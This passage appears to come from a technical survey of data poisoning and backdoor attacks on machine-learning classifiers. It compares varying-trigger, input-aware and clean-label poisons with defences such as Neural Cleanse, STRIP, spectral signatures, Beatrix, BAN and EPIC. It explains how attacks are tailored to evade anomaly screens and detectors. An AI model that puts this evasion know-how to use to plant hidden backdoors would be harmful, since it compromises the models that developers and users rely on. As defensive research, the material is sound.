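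The results against defences are harder to interpret. Neural Cleanse classified all the models as clean, and so did ABS, which looks for single neurons that can push the output towards one label. However, Salem and colleagues ran these tests on models with a backdoor for every label, and Neural Cleanse works poorly when many labels are infected, even if the triggers are fixed. They mention this as a second possible reason for the failure, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of many infected labels from the effect of changing triggers.

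Salem and colleagues also tried MNTD, which trains "meta-classifiers" to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The average suspicion score was 67 for a fixed trigger but only 3.1 for Random Backdoor, 0.5 for BaN and 1.5 for c-BaN. At the default threshold, however, 98% of the meta-classifiers flagged the Random Backdoor model, 74% flagged BaN and 98% flagged c-BaN. Detection of c-BaN fell to 2% only when they trained the attack against a meta-classifier of their own. The triggers already varied before this change, so the drop came from tailoring the attack to the defence.

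Tailoring the attack also helped it evade STRIP. Salem and colleagues halved the strength of the c-BaN patches during training and, on MNIST, moved them to the middle of the image. For some target labels, the entropies of clean and triggered images then overlapped too much for a cutoff to separate them usefully.

The best evidence that variation itself helps the attacker comes from Februus, a defence that cuts out the most influential region of an image and paints over the gap. It reduced the success rate of a fixed trigger to 0.25%, but the three varying attacks still succeeded 72% to 82% of the time.

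### A trigger that works on one image only

A random patch works as a trigger on any image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) instead uses a generator that computes a trigger from each image, meant to work only on that image. If *g*(*x*) is the trigger for image *x*, then adding *g*(*x*) to *x* should produce the target label, but adding *g*(*x*′), the trigger for a different image *x*′, to *x* should leave the correct label unchanged.

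The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. In each round, an image gets one of three treatments:

- With probability 10%, the attacker adds the image's own trigger and uses the target label.
- With probability 10%, the attacker adds another image's trigger and keeps the correct label. Nguyen and Tran call this the cross-trigger mode.
- Otherwise the image stays clean.

The loss also includes a diversity term, ‖*x* − *x*′‖ / ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖, which becomes large if two different images get nearly the same trigger.

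On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 94.65% of clean images correctly and 99.32% of triggered images as the target class. It correctly classified 88.16% of images carrying another image's trigger. This cross-trigger accuracy was higher on MNIST (95.25%) and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs (96.80%), and attack success was above 99% on both.

The models passed Neural Cleanse, and their entropies under STRIP looked like those of clean models. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, couldn't remove the backdoor without a similar loss of ordinary accuracy. Nguyen and Tran didn't test any methods for screening the training data, because in their scenario the attacker trains the model and the customer never sees the data.

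One test left out the cross-trigger mode but kept the diversity term. The triggers still varied, but each now worked on almost any image, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoored model with an anomaly index of 9.43, well above the cutoff of 2. Neural Cleanse only has to find one small pattern that works on most images, so having thousands of them doesn't help the attacker. To evade this defence, the attack needed triggers that don't transfer between images.

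### Which assumptions fail

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, compared several defences on fixed and input-aware triggers. For GTSRB, they trained 172 models with fixed triggers, using four patches, and 43 models with input-aware triggers, one for each possible target label. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned cases a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect method scores 100%. The first three methods flag classes, ABS and MNTD flag whole models, and the last two flag inputs, so it makes more sense to compare scores within a row than between rows.

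| Method | What it relies on | Fixed | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One small pattern works on nearly all images | 75.4% | 12.4% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned representations form their own cluster | 92.5% | 11.1% |
| SCAn | The two groups have different averages but the same spread | 96.2% | 36.9% |
| ABS | A single neuron carries the backdoor | 87.7% | 32.7% |
| MNTD | The model's outputs resemble those of known backdoored models | 85.8% | 69.4% |
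| STRIP | The trigger survives blending with other images | 91.9% | 29.7% |
| SentiNet | The trigger is one compact region that works on other images | 93.8% | 0% |

STRIP and SentiNet fail for much the same reason as Neural Cleanse. STRIP blends the suspect image with other images, while SentiNet pastes the suspect image's most influential region onto other images. In both cases, the trigger no longer matches the image around it, and the cross-trigger mode has trained the network to ignore such triggers.

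Activation clustering and SCAn don't move triggers between images, so their results need a different explanation. Activation clustering still flagged 74% of the infected classes, but it also flagged hundreds of clean ones, so only 6% of its alarms were right. Ma and colleagues plotted the representations for CIFAR-10 and found the clean and poisoned images "deeply fused". The survey by Zhao and colleagues would be right about varying triggers if they always had this effect.

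### Spreading the poison over many directions

The arithmetic behind spectral signatures also seems at first to support the survey. In the earlier example, the trigger shifted 250 poisoned images (5% of a class) by a distance of 10. Splitting these shifts among 20 unrelated directions kept the added variance in each direction below the detection threshold of 0.32.

With 50 directions, each has five images, or 0.1% of the class, and the variance along it grows by only

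0.001 × 0.999 × 100 ≈ 0.1

which is well below 0.32. The total added variance is still about 5, as it would be with a single direction, but none of the 50 stands out from the noise. Since a direction needs at least 16 or so images to show up, a defender could still detect 15 directions but not 16. An attacker who kept the 50 directions but used 1,000 images would be visible again.

However, this calculation is about directions in the representation, while the attacker chooses patterns of pixels. There are many layers between the two, and the network has to give all 50 patterns the same label. One simple way is to compute a single feature that means roughly "there is a trigger here", which would merge the 50 patterns into one direction before the layer that the defender inspects.

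The poison can be detectable even when the shifts only partly merge. Suppose every shift has a part of length 3 in a common direction, and the remaining parts are unrelated to each other. The common part accounts for only 9% of each shift's squared length, but it adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 9 ≈ 0.43 to the variance in that direction, which is above the threshold.

Much of the evidence on whether real networks merge varying triggers comes from Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They planted 150 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, trained a network normally, and measured how many of the 150 each screen removed. Besides spectral signatures, activation clustering and SCAn, they tested SPECTRE, which refines spectral signatures by using robust statistics to estimate how clean representations vary.

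| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same small patch every time (BadNets) | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Same faint picture over the whole image (Blend) | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| One of four patches in each image | 62.7% | 0% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Input-aware trigger | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the input-aware images. Qi and colleagues also computed a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are well separated and close to 0 when they are mixed. The score was 0.44 for the input-aware trigger and 0.47 for BadNets. The network seems to have largely merged the varying triggers, which is consistent with the objection.

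Varying the trigger made the weaker screens less effective. Clustering removed all the BadNets images but less than a third of the input-aware ones. Spectral signatures removed 87.8% of the input-aware images, but the 18 or so that remained were enough for the attack on the retrained network to work 72% of the time. At least in this experiment, though, the faintness of a trigger mattered more than whether it varied. Blend uses a single faint, fixed trigger, and it was harder for all four screens to remove than the input-aware attack. Its silhouette score was only 0.26.

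On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the input-aware images, while plain spectral signatures removed 96% of them but also 18% of the clean data. SPECTRE removed none of the Blend images either, so its failure on the input-aware images doesn't show that varying the trigger is enough to evade it. SPECTRE deletes examples only from the class it rates most suspicious, and it may have picked the wrong class.

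These results seem to conflict with the "deeply fused" representations that Ma and colleagues found, but the two teams used the attack differently. Ma and colleagues used Nguyen and Tran's code, in which the attacker trains the network and includes cross-trigger images. Qi and colleagues let the victim train the network on 150 poisoned images, and they list no cross-trigger images among them. Without such images, training doesn't push the network to check whether a trigger matches its image, so it can learn to assign the target label to any image with a trigger, the kind of shortcut that produces a shared direction.

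### Attacks on latent separability

Qi and colleagues use the term "latent separability" for the assumption that poisoned and clean images form distinct groups in a network's representations. They try to break this assumption by changing only the training data. Their main method, which resembles the cross-trigger mode, adds the trigger to some images but keeps their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer determines the label. To fit these "regularization samples" as well as the mislabelled ones, the network has to combine the trigger with other features of the image, which makes the trigger's signal less dominant.

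This weakens the backdoor too, so Qi and colleagues use weaker triggers in training than in the attack itself. They built two versions:

- **Adap-Blend** cuts the faint picture used by Blend into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image, at slightly lower opacity. After deployment, the attacker uses the whole picture at normal opacity. The training set gets 150 mislabelled images and 150 regularization samples.
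- **Adap-Patch** adds one of four semi-transparent patches to each training image, and the attacker later uses two opaque patches together. It has 150 mislabelled images and 300 regularization samples.

On CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time and Adap-Patch 97.5%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the mislabelled images. Spectral signatures removed 13% of them for Adap-Blend and 10% for Adap-Patch, while SPECTRE removed 7% for Adap-Blend and none for Adap-Patch. When the model was retrained after each screening, Adap-Blend still succeeded at least 62% of the time and Adap-Patch at least 93%. The silhouette scores, which measure how well clusters separate, were around 0.1.

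Both attacks vary their triggers, but that may not be why they succeed. Qi and colleagues tested this by removing one component at a time from Adap-Blend. The table shows the results when SPECTRE screened the data.

| Version of Adap-Blend | Attack success, no screen | Poison removed | Attack success after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, weakened triggers only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Regularization samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
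| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Varied and weakened triggers alone helped a little against SPECTRE, which removes 96% of the poisoned images in ordinary Blend, but the attack still collapsed after screening. Regularization samples alone hid the poison better but made the backdoor unreliable. The attack needed both the triggers and the samples to work well.

The attacks also became much easier to detect with as many as 1,000 mislabelled images. On a different network architecture, VGG-16, spectral signatures removed over half of the mislabelled images even with the usual 150.

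An attack that evades one family of screens may not evade the others. Neural Cleanse, used to find and then unlearn the trigger, cut Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2%, and STRIP detected 99.9% of Adap-Patch's triggered inputs after deployment. The attacker can avoid STRIP by using a single weaker patch, but then the attack works only about a quarter of the time. Neural Cleanse barely helped against Adap-Blend. Retraining the suspect network to match a cleaned-up copy of itself reduced Adap-Blend's success rate to 9.5%, but also lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

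### Detectors for varying triggers

Beatrix, a detector that Ma and colleagues propose, examines how features occur together. For example, two features might each be either on (1) or off (0). In clean images, both are on half the time and both are off the other half. In poisoned images, exactly one is on, and it is equally likely to be either one. Each feature averages 0.5 in both groups, so comparing these averages can't distinguish the groups. But the product of the two features averages 0.5 in clean images and 0 in poisoned ones.

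A Gram matrix records such products for every pair of channels in a layer. Each channel is a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the network detects some feature. If *v* is the matrix with one row per channel, the Gram matrix is *vv*ᵀ. Beatrix also computes versions after raising the entries of *v* to a higher power, which gives more weight to strong activations. For each class, the defender uses about 30 clean images to find the normal range of every entry in these Gram matrices. The range is the median plus or minus ten times the median distance from it. An input is suspicious if its Gram matrix entries fall too far outside these ranges.

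On GTSRB, Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1% in finding the classes targeted by input-aware triggers, compared with 96.8% for fixed ones. For individual inputs, it scored 99.8% on input-aware triggers and 98.1% on fixed ones, so the variation that defeated STRIP did not lower Beatrix's score there. Beatrix could identify the infected class with only eight clean images per class, and it tolerated up to five poisoned images among the 30 supposedly clean ones. It did less well on text. When a language model wrote a different trigger sentence for each comment, Beatrix caught 75% of the triggered comments while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones.

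ASSET, which Pan, Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, makes poisoned examples separate from clean ones instead of relying on them to separate by themselves. The defender trains a network to have a low loss on a small clean set and a high loss on the suspect data. These two goals roughly cancel out for clean examples but not for poisoned ones, so the loss on the poisoned examples rises and the defender can identify them.

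A third approach inspects the finished model and needs no triggered inputs. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector of this kind, which is named for backdoors activated by neuron noise and is unrelated to the BaN attack. The defender makes small changes to the model's parameters that increase the loss on clean images as much as possible. The resulting errors are spread over many labels in a clean model, but in a backdoored model many of them go to the target label, because the changes partly activate the backdoor. The defender then strengthens this effect by masking the features that the model needs for correct answers.

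Xu and colleagues trained 20 models per attack for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10. BAN flagged 59 of the 60 models with input-aware triggers, 59 of the 60 with BadNets triggers, and none of the 60 clean ones. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the input-aware models but 56 of the BadNets models.

Another detector, BTI-DBF, had the opposite weakness. On one architecture, its original version flagged 19 of the 20 input-aware models but only 5 of the 20 BadNets models and none of the Blend models. Xu and colleagues traced this to a missing penalty term, and once they added it, the detector found 18 of the BadNets models and all of the Blend models. So fixed triggers are easier to find for only some detectors, and a detector designed for newer attacks can be worse at finding older ones.

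Xu and colleagues suggest that BadNets leaves a less prominent trace in the features. They measured the model's loss using only the supposed backdoor features and got 0.26 for BadNets and 2.25 for the input-aware attack. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a ten-class model that guesses uniformly has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. In the input-aware model, the mask assigned only about 4% of the features to the backdoor, so the loss may be high simply because those features contained almost no information.

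In their tests of backdoor removal, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images reduced the success rate of BadNets only from 99.4% to 87.8%, but reduced that of the input-aware attack from 97.9% to 0.5%. Perhaps a backdoor that depends on a precise match between trigger and image is more fragile than one that responds to a white square. Fine-tuning that included the neuron noise reduced both success rates to below 2%. A developer with some clean data might therefore find a backdoor with a varying trigger harder to detect but much easier to remove.

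### What the attacker must control

Random Backdoor, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch need access only to the training data. BaN and c-BaN were designed for an attacker who trains the model, but Salem and colleagues showed that the generator can be trained separately from the target model. They trained generators on CIFAR-10, used them to poison MNIST, and reached a 100% success rate with a poisoning rate of about 10%.

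Nguyen and Tran's attack originally required control of the whole training process. The data-only version that Qi and colleagues tested still worked 97.5% of the time, but it was much easier to screen. Qi and colleagues also note that the attacks that had made poisoned and clean representations completely indistinguishable all controlled training, and that even Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch leave some difference. This matters for the choice of defence. A developer who trains a model on outside data can screen the data and faces the weaker attacks, while a customer who buys a finished model may face the stronger ones and has to rely on tools like Beatrix and BAN. (Input-aware triggers don't even require poisoning: Pang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, searched for network architectures that are vulnerable to them after training on clean data.)

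In all the attacks in this section, the poisoning ends before deployment, even when the attacker trains a generator and a classifier together. Afterwards, the attacker can still compute new triggers for new images. With c-BaN, the attacker can also keep submitting the same image with different patches until one gets past a filter. But these new triggers don't change what the model has learned, so if a defender removes the backdoor, the same attack won't restore it.

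## Fixed poisons built to pass anomaly screening

An attacker can design a fixed poison to get past anomaly screening, even when the poisoned examples are all nearly identical. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built such poisons against a spam filter and a film review classifier. These poisons have no trigger. The attacker chooses all of them before training, aiming to make the model wrong as often as possible on ordinary inputs.

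The models are linear classifiers. The spam filter counts how often each word occurs in an email, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results. It labels the email spam if the total is positive and legitimate if it is negative. The training set, from the Enron email collection, has 4,137 emails, with counts for 5,116 words. The attacker can add 3% more emails, or about 124. The developer then deletes the 5% of each class that look most anomalous and trains on the rest.

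### Five filters

The developer can choose among five filters, each with its own score for how anomalous an email is. In the table, *x* is the list of word counts in an email, *y* is its label (+1 or −1), *μ* is the average *x* for emails with that label, *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the averages for the +1 and −1 emails, and *θ* is the list of weights in a model trained on all the data. *Px* is the part of *x* along the directions in which the data are largest (the top singular vectors).

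| Filter | Score | Emails it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | ‖*x* − *μ*‖ | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Absolute value of (*μ*₊ − *μ*₋) · (*x* − *μ*) | Those far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | max(0, 1 − *y* *θ* · *x*) | Those that the model fits badly |
| SVD | ‖*x* − *Px*‖ | Those with a large part outside the main directions |
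| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest example | Those with few others close by |

The developer has no clean reference data, so all five filters compute their averages, directions and distances from data that include the poison.

Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged an attack by its result against whichever filter limited it most. Their strongest attack raised the error rate on new Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and on 25,000 IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%. A second version was slightly weaker, reaching 22.5% on Enron, but it needed only 27 seconds on two processor cores to find a poison that raised the error rate to 17%.

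Older attacks were much less effective. The most common is the "optimal" attack that Paudice and colleagues caught with an outlier filter. Even when Koh and colleagues constrained its poison to stay within the limits of the first two filters, the error rate on Enron stayed below 10%. Another older attack, which already took those two filters into account, reached only 10% because the loss filter caught much of its poison.

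Label flipping was the least effective attack, adding only about two percentage points to the error rate even against the distance filter alone. Paudice and colleagues concluded that label flipping is the more harmful attack once the developer screens the data. That was true when the competing attacks ignored the screen, but an attacker who plans for the screen can do far more damage by choosing the inputs as well as the labels.

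### The room that a filter leaves

The distance and slab filters depend on class averages, which a small amount of poison can't move far. If 3% of a class lies 10 units away from the rest, the average moves by only 0.3 units. The attacker can therefore work out in advance which region the filter will accept, and search inside it for the most harmful poison.

This region is large when the data has many dimensions. In the earlier example, with 512 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, a typical clean example is √512, or about 23 units, from the average, so a filter that deletes the most distant 5% needs a cutoff of about 24. A clean example's distance comes from small deviations in all 512 directions, but the attacker can put the whole distance into a single direction, in which clean examples rarely deviate by more than 3. The slab filter prevents this along the line between the class averages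 but not in the directions perpendicular to it. Koh and colleagues relate their results to a known weakness of many traditional robust estimators, whose error grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

The loss filter is harder to plan for, because its scores come from a model that the poison itself has changed. The attacker therefore first chooses "decoy" weights that the developer should end up with. These weights should make many errors on new emails but still fit the clean training data fairly well, since a small amount of poison couldn't otherwise pull the model towards them. The attacker finds them by training a model on the clean data plus some test emails with flipped labels, then looks for poisoned emails that the current model fits badly but the decoy model fits well. Training on these emails moves the model towards the decoy, so they have a low loss by the time the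 filter computes its scores. Requiring the decoy model to fit the poisoned emails well raised the older attack's result against the loss filter from 10% to 24%.

### Two effects of repetition

The other two filters are very sensitive to small groups of examples, so an attacker can exploit them by putting many poisoned emails in nearly the same place. Six identical emails pass the nearest-neighbour filter however strange they are, because each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. A cluster also helps against the loss filter, because a model reduces its total loss more by fitting sixty copies of an email than by fitting one.

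Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker can do as much harm with two distinct poisoned examples as with many, for two common kinds of linear classifier, support vector machines and logistic regression. The two examples, one for each label and repeated as often as necessary, can produce any set of weights that many different poisoned examples can.

The reason is easiest to see for the support vector machine, which uses the loss in the table. If an example has a positive loss, its gradient is −*yx*. Sixty such emails with the label +1 therefore contribute

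−(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₆₀) = −60 *x̄*

where *x̄* is their average. Sixty copies of *x̄* contribute exactly the same amount. Training settles where the gradients of all examples, together with a term that keeps the weights small, add up to zero, so it settles on the same weights in both cases. The average also passes the filter if the accepted region is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. This holds for the distance, slab, loss and SVD filters. The proof treats the region as fixed, although in practice it shifts a little when the attacker merges the poison, usually in the attacker's favour.

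A developer could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can evade this by adding a little noise to each copy. In the email experiments, rounding already makes the copies differ. The search may return 0.3 occurrences of a word, which the attacker rounds up to 1 in 30% of the emails and down to 0 in the rest. This scatters the cluster, so Koh and colleagues repeated each rounded email two or three times to keep it tight.

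Repetition has the opposite effect on a spectral screen, making the poison easier to detect. Suppose a class has 2,000 clean emails and one poisoned email that lies 10 units from their average and at least 5 units from each of them. By the formula for spectral signatures, *e*(1 − *e*)|*v*|², the poisoned email adds about 0.05 to the variance in its direction, which is probably too little to notice. The nearest-neighbour filter gives it a score of at least 5. With sixty copies, the added variance rises more than fiftyfold, to about 2.8, while the nearest-neighbour score drops to zero, so that filter misses them.

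Spectral signatures and the SVD filter both find the strongest directions in the data, but they use them in opposite ways. Spectral signatures deletes examples that lie far out along the top direction, while the SVD filter deletes examples with a large component outside the top directions. A large enough cluster of poison shifts one of these directions towards the cluster, which raises the poison's score under spectral signatures and lowers it under the SVD filter.

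So the survey's claim that fixed patterns are easier to detect can hold for a poison under one screen and fail for the same poison under another. Koh and colleagues didn't test spectral signatures, and the method might not have caught their clusters, because the variance from the poison would have to stand out from the large natural variance in word counts.

Anomaly filters work best on errors that arise independently, such as faulty sensor readings, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples. A developer can make coordination less useful by measuring distances only to trusted examples, so that poisoned examples can't serve as each other's neighbours. Koh and colleagues note that the detector of Paudice and colleagues works this way, but that trusted data can be expensive to collect. It is also unclear whether a small trusted set can stop the poison without leading the developer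 to delete unusual but genuine examples.

### How much the attacker has to know

In these experiments, the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the developer's training procedure, and accounts for all five filters. Koh and colleagues defend this as a worst case, which is reasonable for testing a defence. So the 24% figure is closer to an estimate of what a very well-informed attacker could do than to a forecast for real spam filters.

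They also tested attacks in which the attacker was wrong about the training procedure. In one test, the developer used a different loss function, and in another, a single quick pass through the data instead of exact optimization. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage considerably, presumably because the attacker had chosen emails that would have a low loss under one particular model. Keeping training details secret could therefore help a developer, though an attacker can respond by leaving a larger margin for error.

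Stronger regularization generally made the attacks more harmful against the distance filter. This is counterintuitive because regularization, a penalty on large weights, limits how much any single example can change the model, so it looks like a simple form of robust training. The attacks probably do more harm because a heavily restricted model can't fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse.

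The damage also depends on the dataset. The same methods raised the error rate from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish, but had almost no effect on a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. This agrees with earlier proofs that the distance and slab filters limit the possible damage on these two datasets. Koh and colleagues suspect that emails and reviews are more vulnerable because they have more dimensions and their classes are harder to separate, but they leave the question open.

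The search also works only if training has a single best solution that the attacker can calculate, which is true of linear classifiers but not of neural networks. The poisoned emails only have to pass a filter, so their word counts may not correspond to any grammatical email, and a person who read one might notice the wrong label.

### Clean-label poisons for deep networks

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, overcame both limits with a different kind of poison. Their attacker wants a network to misclassify one particular image, for example by labeling a photograph of an otter as a Labrador. The attacker doesn't alter that photograph and can only make small changes to some training pictures of Labradors, which keep their correct label.

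If the attacker could add the otter picture to the training data with the label "Labrador", the network would simply learn it. At each step, that picture would contribute some gradient *g*. The attack tries to produce the same push with the Labrador pictures. The attacker takes a network already trained on clean data, computes *g*, and adjusts the pixels of the poisoned pictures to minimize

1 − (*g* · *p*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*p*‖)

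where *p* is the sum of the poisoned pictures' gradients. This quantity is 0 when *p* and *g* point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Training on the poisoned pictures then also teaches the network the false label for the otter. Because developers usually crop, shift and flip training pictures at random, the attacker does the same during the search, so that the effect survives.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 1% of the training images, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack worked in 90% of trials on networks that the victim trained from scratch. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8 levels gave an 80% success rate. The attack was weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose network the attacker couldn't inspect. With changes of up to 32 levels, the false label ranked first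 in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

The gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues is static poisoning, but it uses no trigger, and the poisoned pictures share no visible pattern. It wasn't tailored to any particular filter either. Poison Frogs, an older method, moves the poisoned pictures close to the target in the network's representations, which a screen can look for. Matching gradients across the whole network doesn't require this, and the poisons it produced were about as far from the centre of their class as clean pictures were.

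Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 images, or 4% of CIFAR-10, and applied an outlier filter. At the 10% setting, the filter removed 248 poisoned images and 252 clean ones, whereas random deletion would have removed 200 and 300. At the 20% setting, it removed 467 poisoned images, compared with 400 by chance. These figures imply that the filter was working within a single class of 5,000 images, because the 500 images removed at the 10% setting are 10% of such a class, and the chance figures assume that 40% of the images, or 2,000, were poisoned.

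The filter was barely better than guessing, but the test was difficult. When 40% of a class is poisoned, the poison is hardly an anomaly, and it strongly influences what counts as normal. The usual version of the attack poisons only a quarter as many images. The number of poisoned images removed also doesn't measure how much the filter weakened the attack, because the attack may depend on a small number of them.

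Differentially private training weakened the attack, but to push the success rate below 15%, Geiping and colleagues had to add so much noise that accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. They used a simplified version that limits the gradient of each batch, not of each example. An attacker who knew the noise level could recover some of the lost success by adding similar noise while preparing the poison.

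### Removing the few poisons that matter

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, published two years later, offers a better answer. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tested subsets of the poisoned images to find the smallest that still made the attack work. For networks trained from scratch, only about 8% of the images (roughly 40 of 500) were needed. The rest could stay in the training set without making the attack succeed.

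Small pixel changes can bring only some images close to the target's gradient. During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their own class. Each poison starts from a different image and its gradient changes differently, so for a while the poisons' gradients are also unlike each other. A developer can therefore look for examples whose gradients are isolated. Deleting the examples with the highest loss or lowest confidence works much less well, because it removes many clean images and misses effective poisons.

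Their method, EPIC, works as follows:

1. Train the network normally for 10 to 30 passes through the data.
2. Within each class, compute a short version of every example's gradient, using only the last layer.
3. Choose a set of representative examples, called medoids, so that every example has a medoid with a similar gradient. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
4. Assign each example to its nearest medoid, and delete any medoid that has no other examples assigned to it.
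5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few passes.

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on 100 datasets prepared by the Witches' Brew team. In each dataset, 1% of the images were poisoned, with changes of at most 8 levels. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 networks trained for 200 passes.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
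| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% | 2 h 33 min |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 80.7% | 1 h 23 min |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.7% | 1 h 35 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1 h 28 min |

With 10% medoids, EPIC stopped nearly all the attacks and lowered accuracy by about two and a half points. The larger settings stopped only a few more attacks and lowered accuracy much more.

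The results for the two older screens are surprising because these poisons share no trigger. Spectral signatures still cut the success rate from 45% to 10%, so screening is more useful against this attack than one would expect from the number of poisons removed. Deleting so many images might explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of a poisoned ImageNet training set, the attack still worked in all five runs.

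When the attacker could change pixels by up to 16 levels, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on networks trained for 40 passes. EPIC reduced this to 10% at its smallest setting and 0% at its middle one. A competing form of robust training creates its own poisons during training and teaches the network to resist them. It did about as well, lowering the success rate to 10% at its middle setting and 0% at its strongest, but took roughly six times as long as EPIC. EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also matches gradients. It lowered that attack's success rate from 79% to 12%, and accuracy fell by six points.

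Yang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the training loss, which is that deleting isolated examples won't change the course of training much. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the deleted examples include the poison.

They also didn't test EPIC against poisons designed to evade it. EPIC deletes examples whose gradients are isolated, so it has the same weakness as the nearest-neighbour filter, but in gradient space. An attacker would need several effective poisons whose gradients stay close together throughout training, so that none is isolated. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation and to weaken the attack, and they found that starting from similar pictures isn't enough. They leave open whether choosing the starting pictures more cleverly would work. If it did, the poisons would again resemble each other, which might make them easier for a spectral screen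 to find.

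## Perturbed photographs and artworks that cannot be changed after publication

Unlike the poisoners discussed so far, people who alter their own photographs or artworks are defending themselves. They expect a company to scrape their pictures without permission, and they want its model to fail on them. Researchers still call these people "attackers" and the company the "defender", although the company is the one invading their privacy. "User" and "trainer" are clearer terms.

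Perturbing photographs or artworks before posting them is normally static poisoning, because the user alters each picture only once and can't see the trainer's model. The poison is also clean-label, since a photograph of Alice is still labeled with Alice's name. It uses no trigger, because the user wants the model to misidentify any ordinary photograph of them.

### How Fawkes and LowKey alter photographs

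A large face-recognition system usually uses a feature extractor, a network that computes a representation of each face. The trainer stores the representations of known people's pictures. To identify a new photograph, the system finds the stored picture with the nearest representation and returns the name attached to it. If Alice's stored pictures have misleading representations, the representation of a new photograph of her will be closer to that of someone else's picture. This is poisoning in a slightly broader sense than before, because the trainer may never use her pictures to train the network.

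Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe a tool that moves the user's pictures towards those of another person. The tool first picks a target person whose representations are very different from the user's. It then pairs each photograph *x* with a picture *x*ₜ of the target, and searches for a small change δ, the "cloak", that minimizes

distance between Φ(*x*ₜ) and Φ(*x* + δ)

where Φ is a feature extractor. A limit on the visible difference keeps the photograph looking normal.

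Fawkes cloaks are both varying and defence-aware. Each photograph gets a different cloak, which Shan and colleagues expect to make cloaks hard to detect and remove. The tool also targets a real person's representation, so the altered pictures don't have extreme values that an anomaly screen would catch.

In their tests, cloaks protected the user at least 95% of the time when the tool computed them on an extractor trained to resist small changes. These "robust" cloaks also worked every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. Ordinary cloaks worked every time against Microsoft's service, but only 34% of the time against Amazon's and never against Face++'s. However, the commercial tests involved only one person, a co-author, with 50 cloaked photographs and 32 clean ones for testing.

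*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) moves each picture's representation as far as possible from the original, rather than towards another person's. It does this for four extractors at once, which is meant to make the change also work on extractors the tool has never used. It also maximises the distance measured after blurring the altered picture, which favours smooth changes that a denoising filter can't easily remove.

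Cherepanova and colleagues compared the two tools on a much larger set of celebrity photographs, with 100 protected people. The table shows how often the commercial services recognized those people.

| Service | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among 50 best matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

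Fawkes did far worse here than in its original tests. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that those tests used a very small gallery, and that Fawkes assumes the trainer will train a model on each person's pictures, something large systems generally don't do. LowKey's results look excellent, but they cover only the services that existed at the time.

### Why the trainer can wait

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make this limitation precise with their one-round and many-round games. In the one-round game, the trainer builds a single model, and LowKey clearly wins against Amazon and Microsoft.

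In the many-round version, the user posts new pictures in every round, and the trainer keeps all the old ones. Suppose the user improves the tool every year, and in the fifth year the trainer finds a method that defeats the alterations from the first three years. The trainer can then build a model from those three years of pictures alone, so the user's later improvements to the tool don't help.

Faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognize them at 30, so an alteration to a photograph might have to keep working for a decade. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone finds a way to defeat it, the alteration has an 80% chance of working for one year but only about an 11% chance of working for ten.

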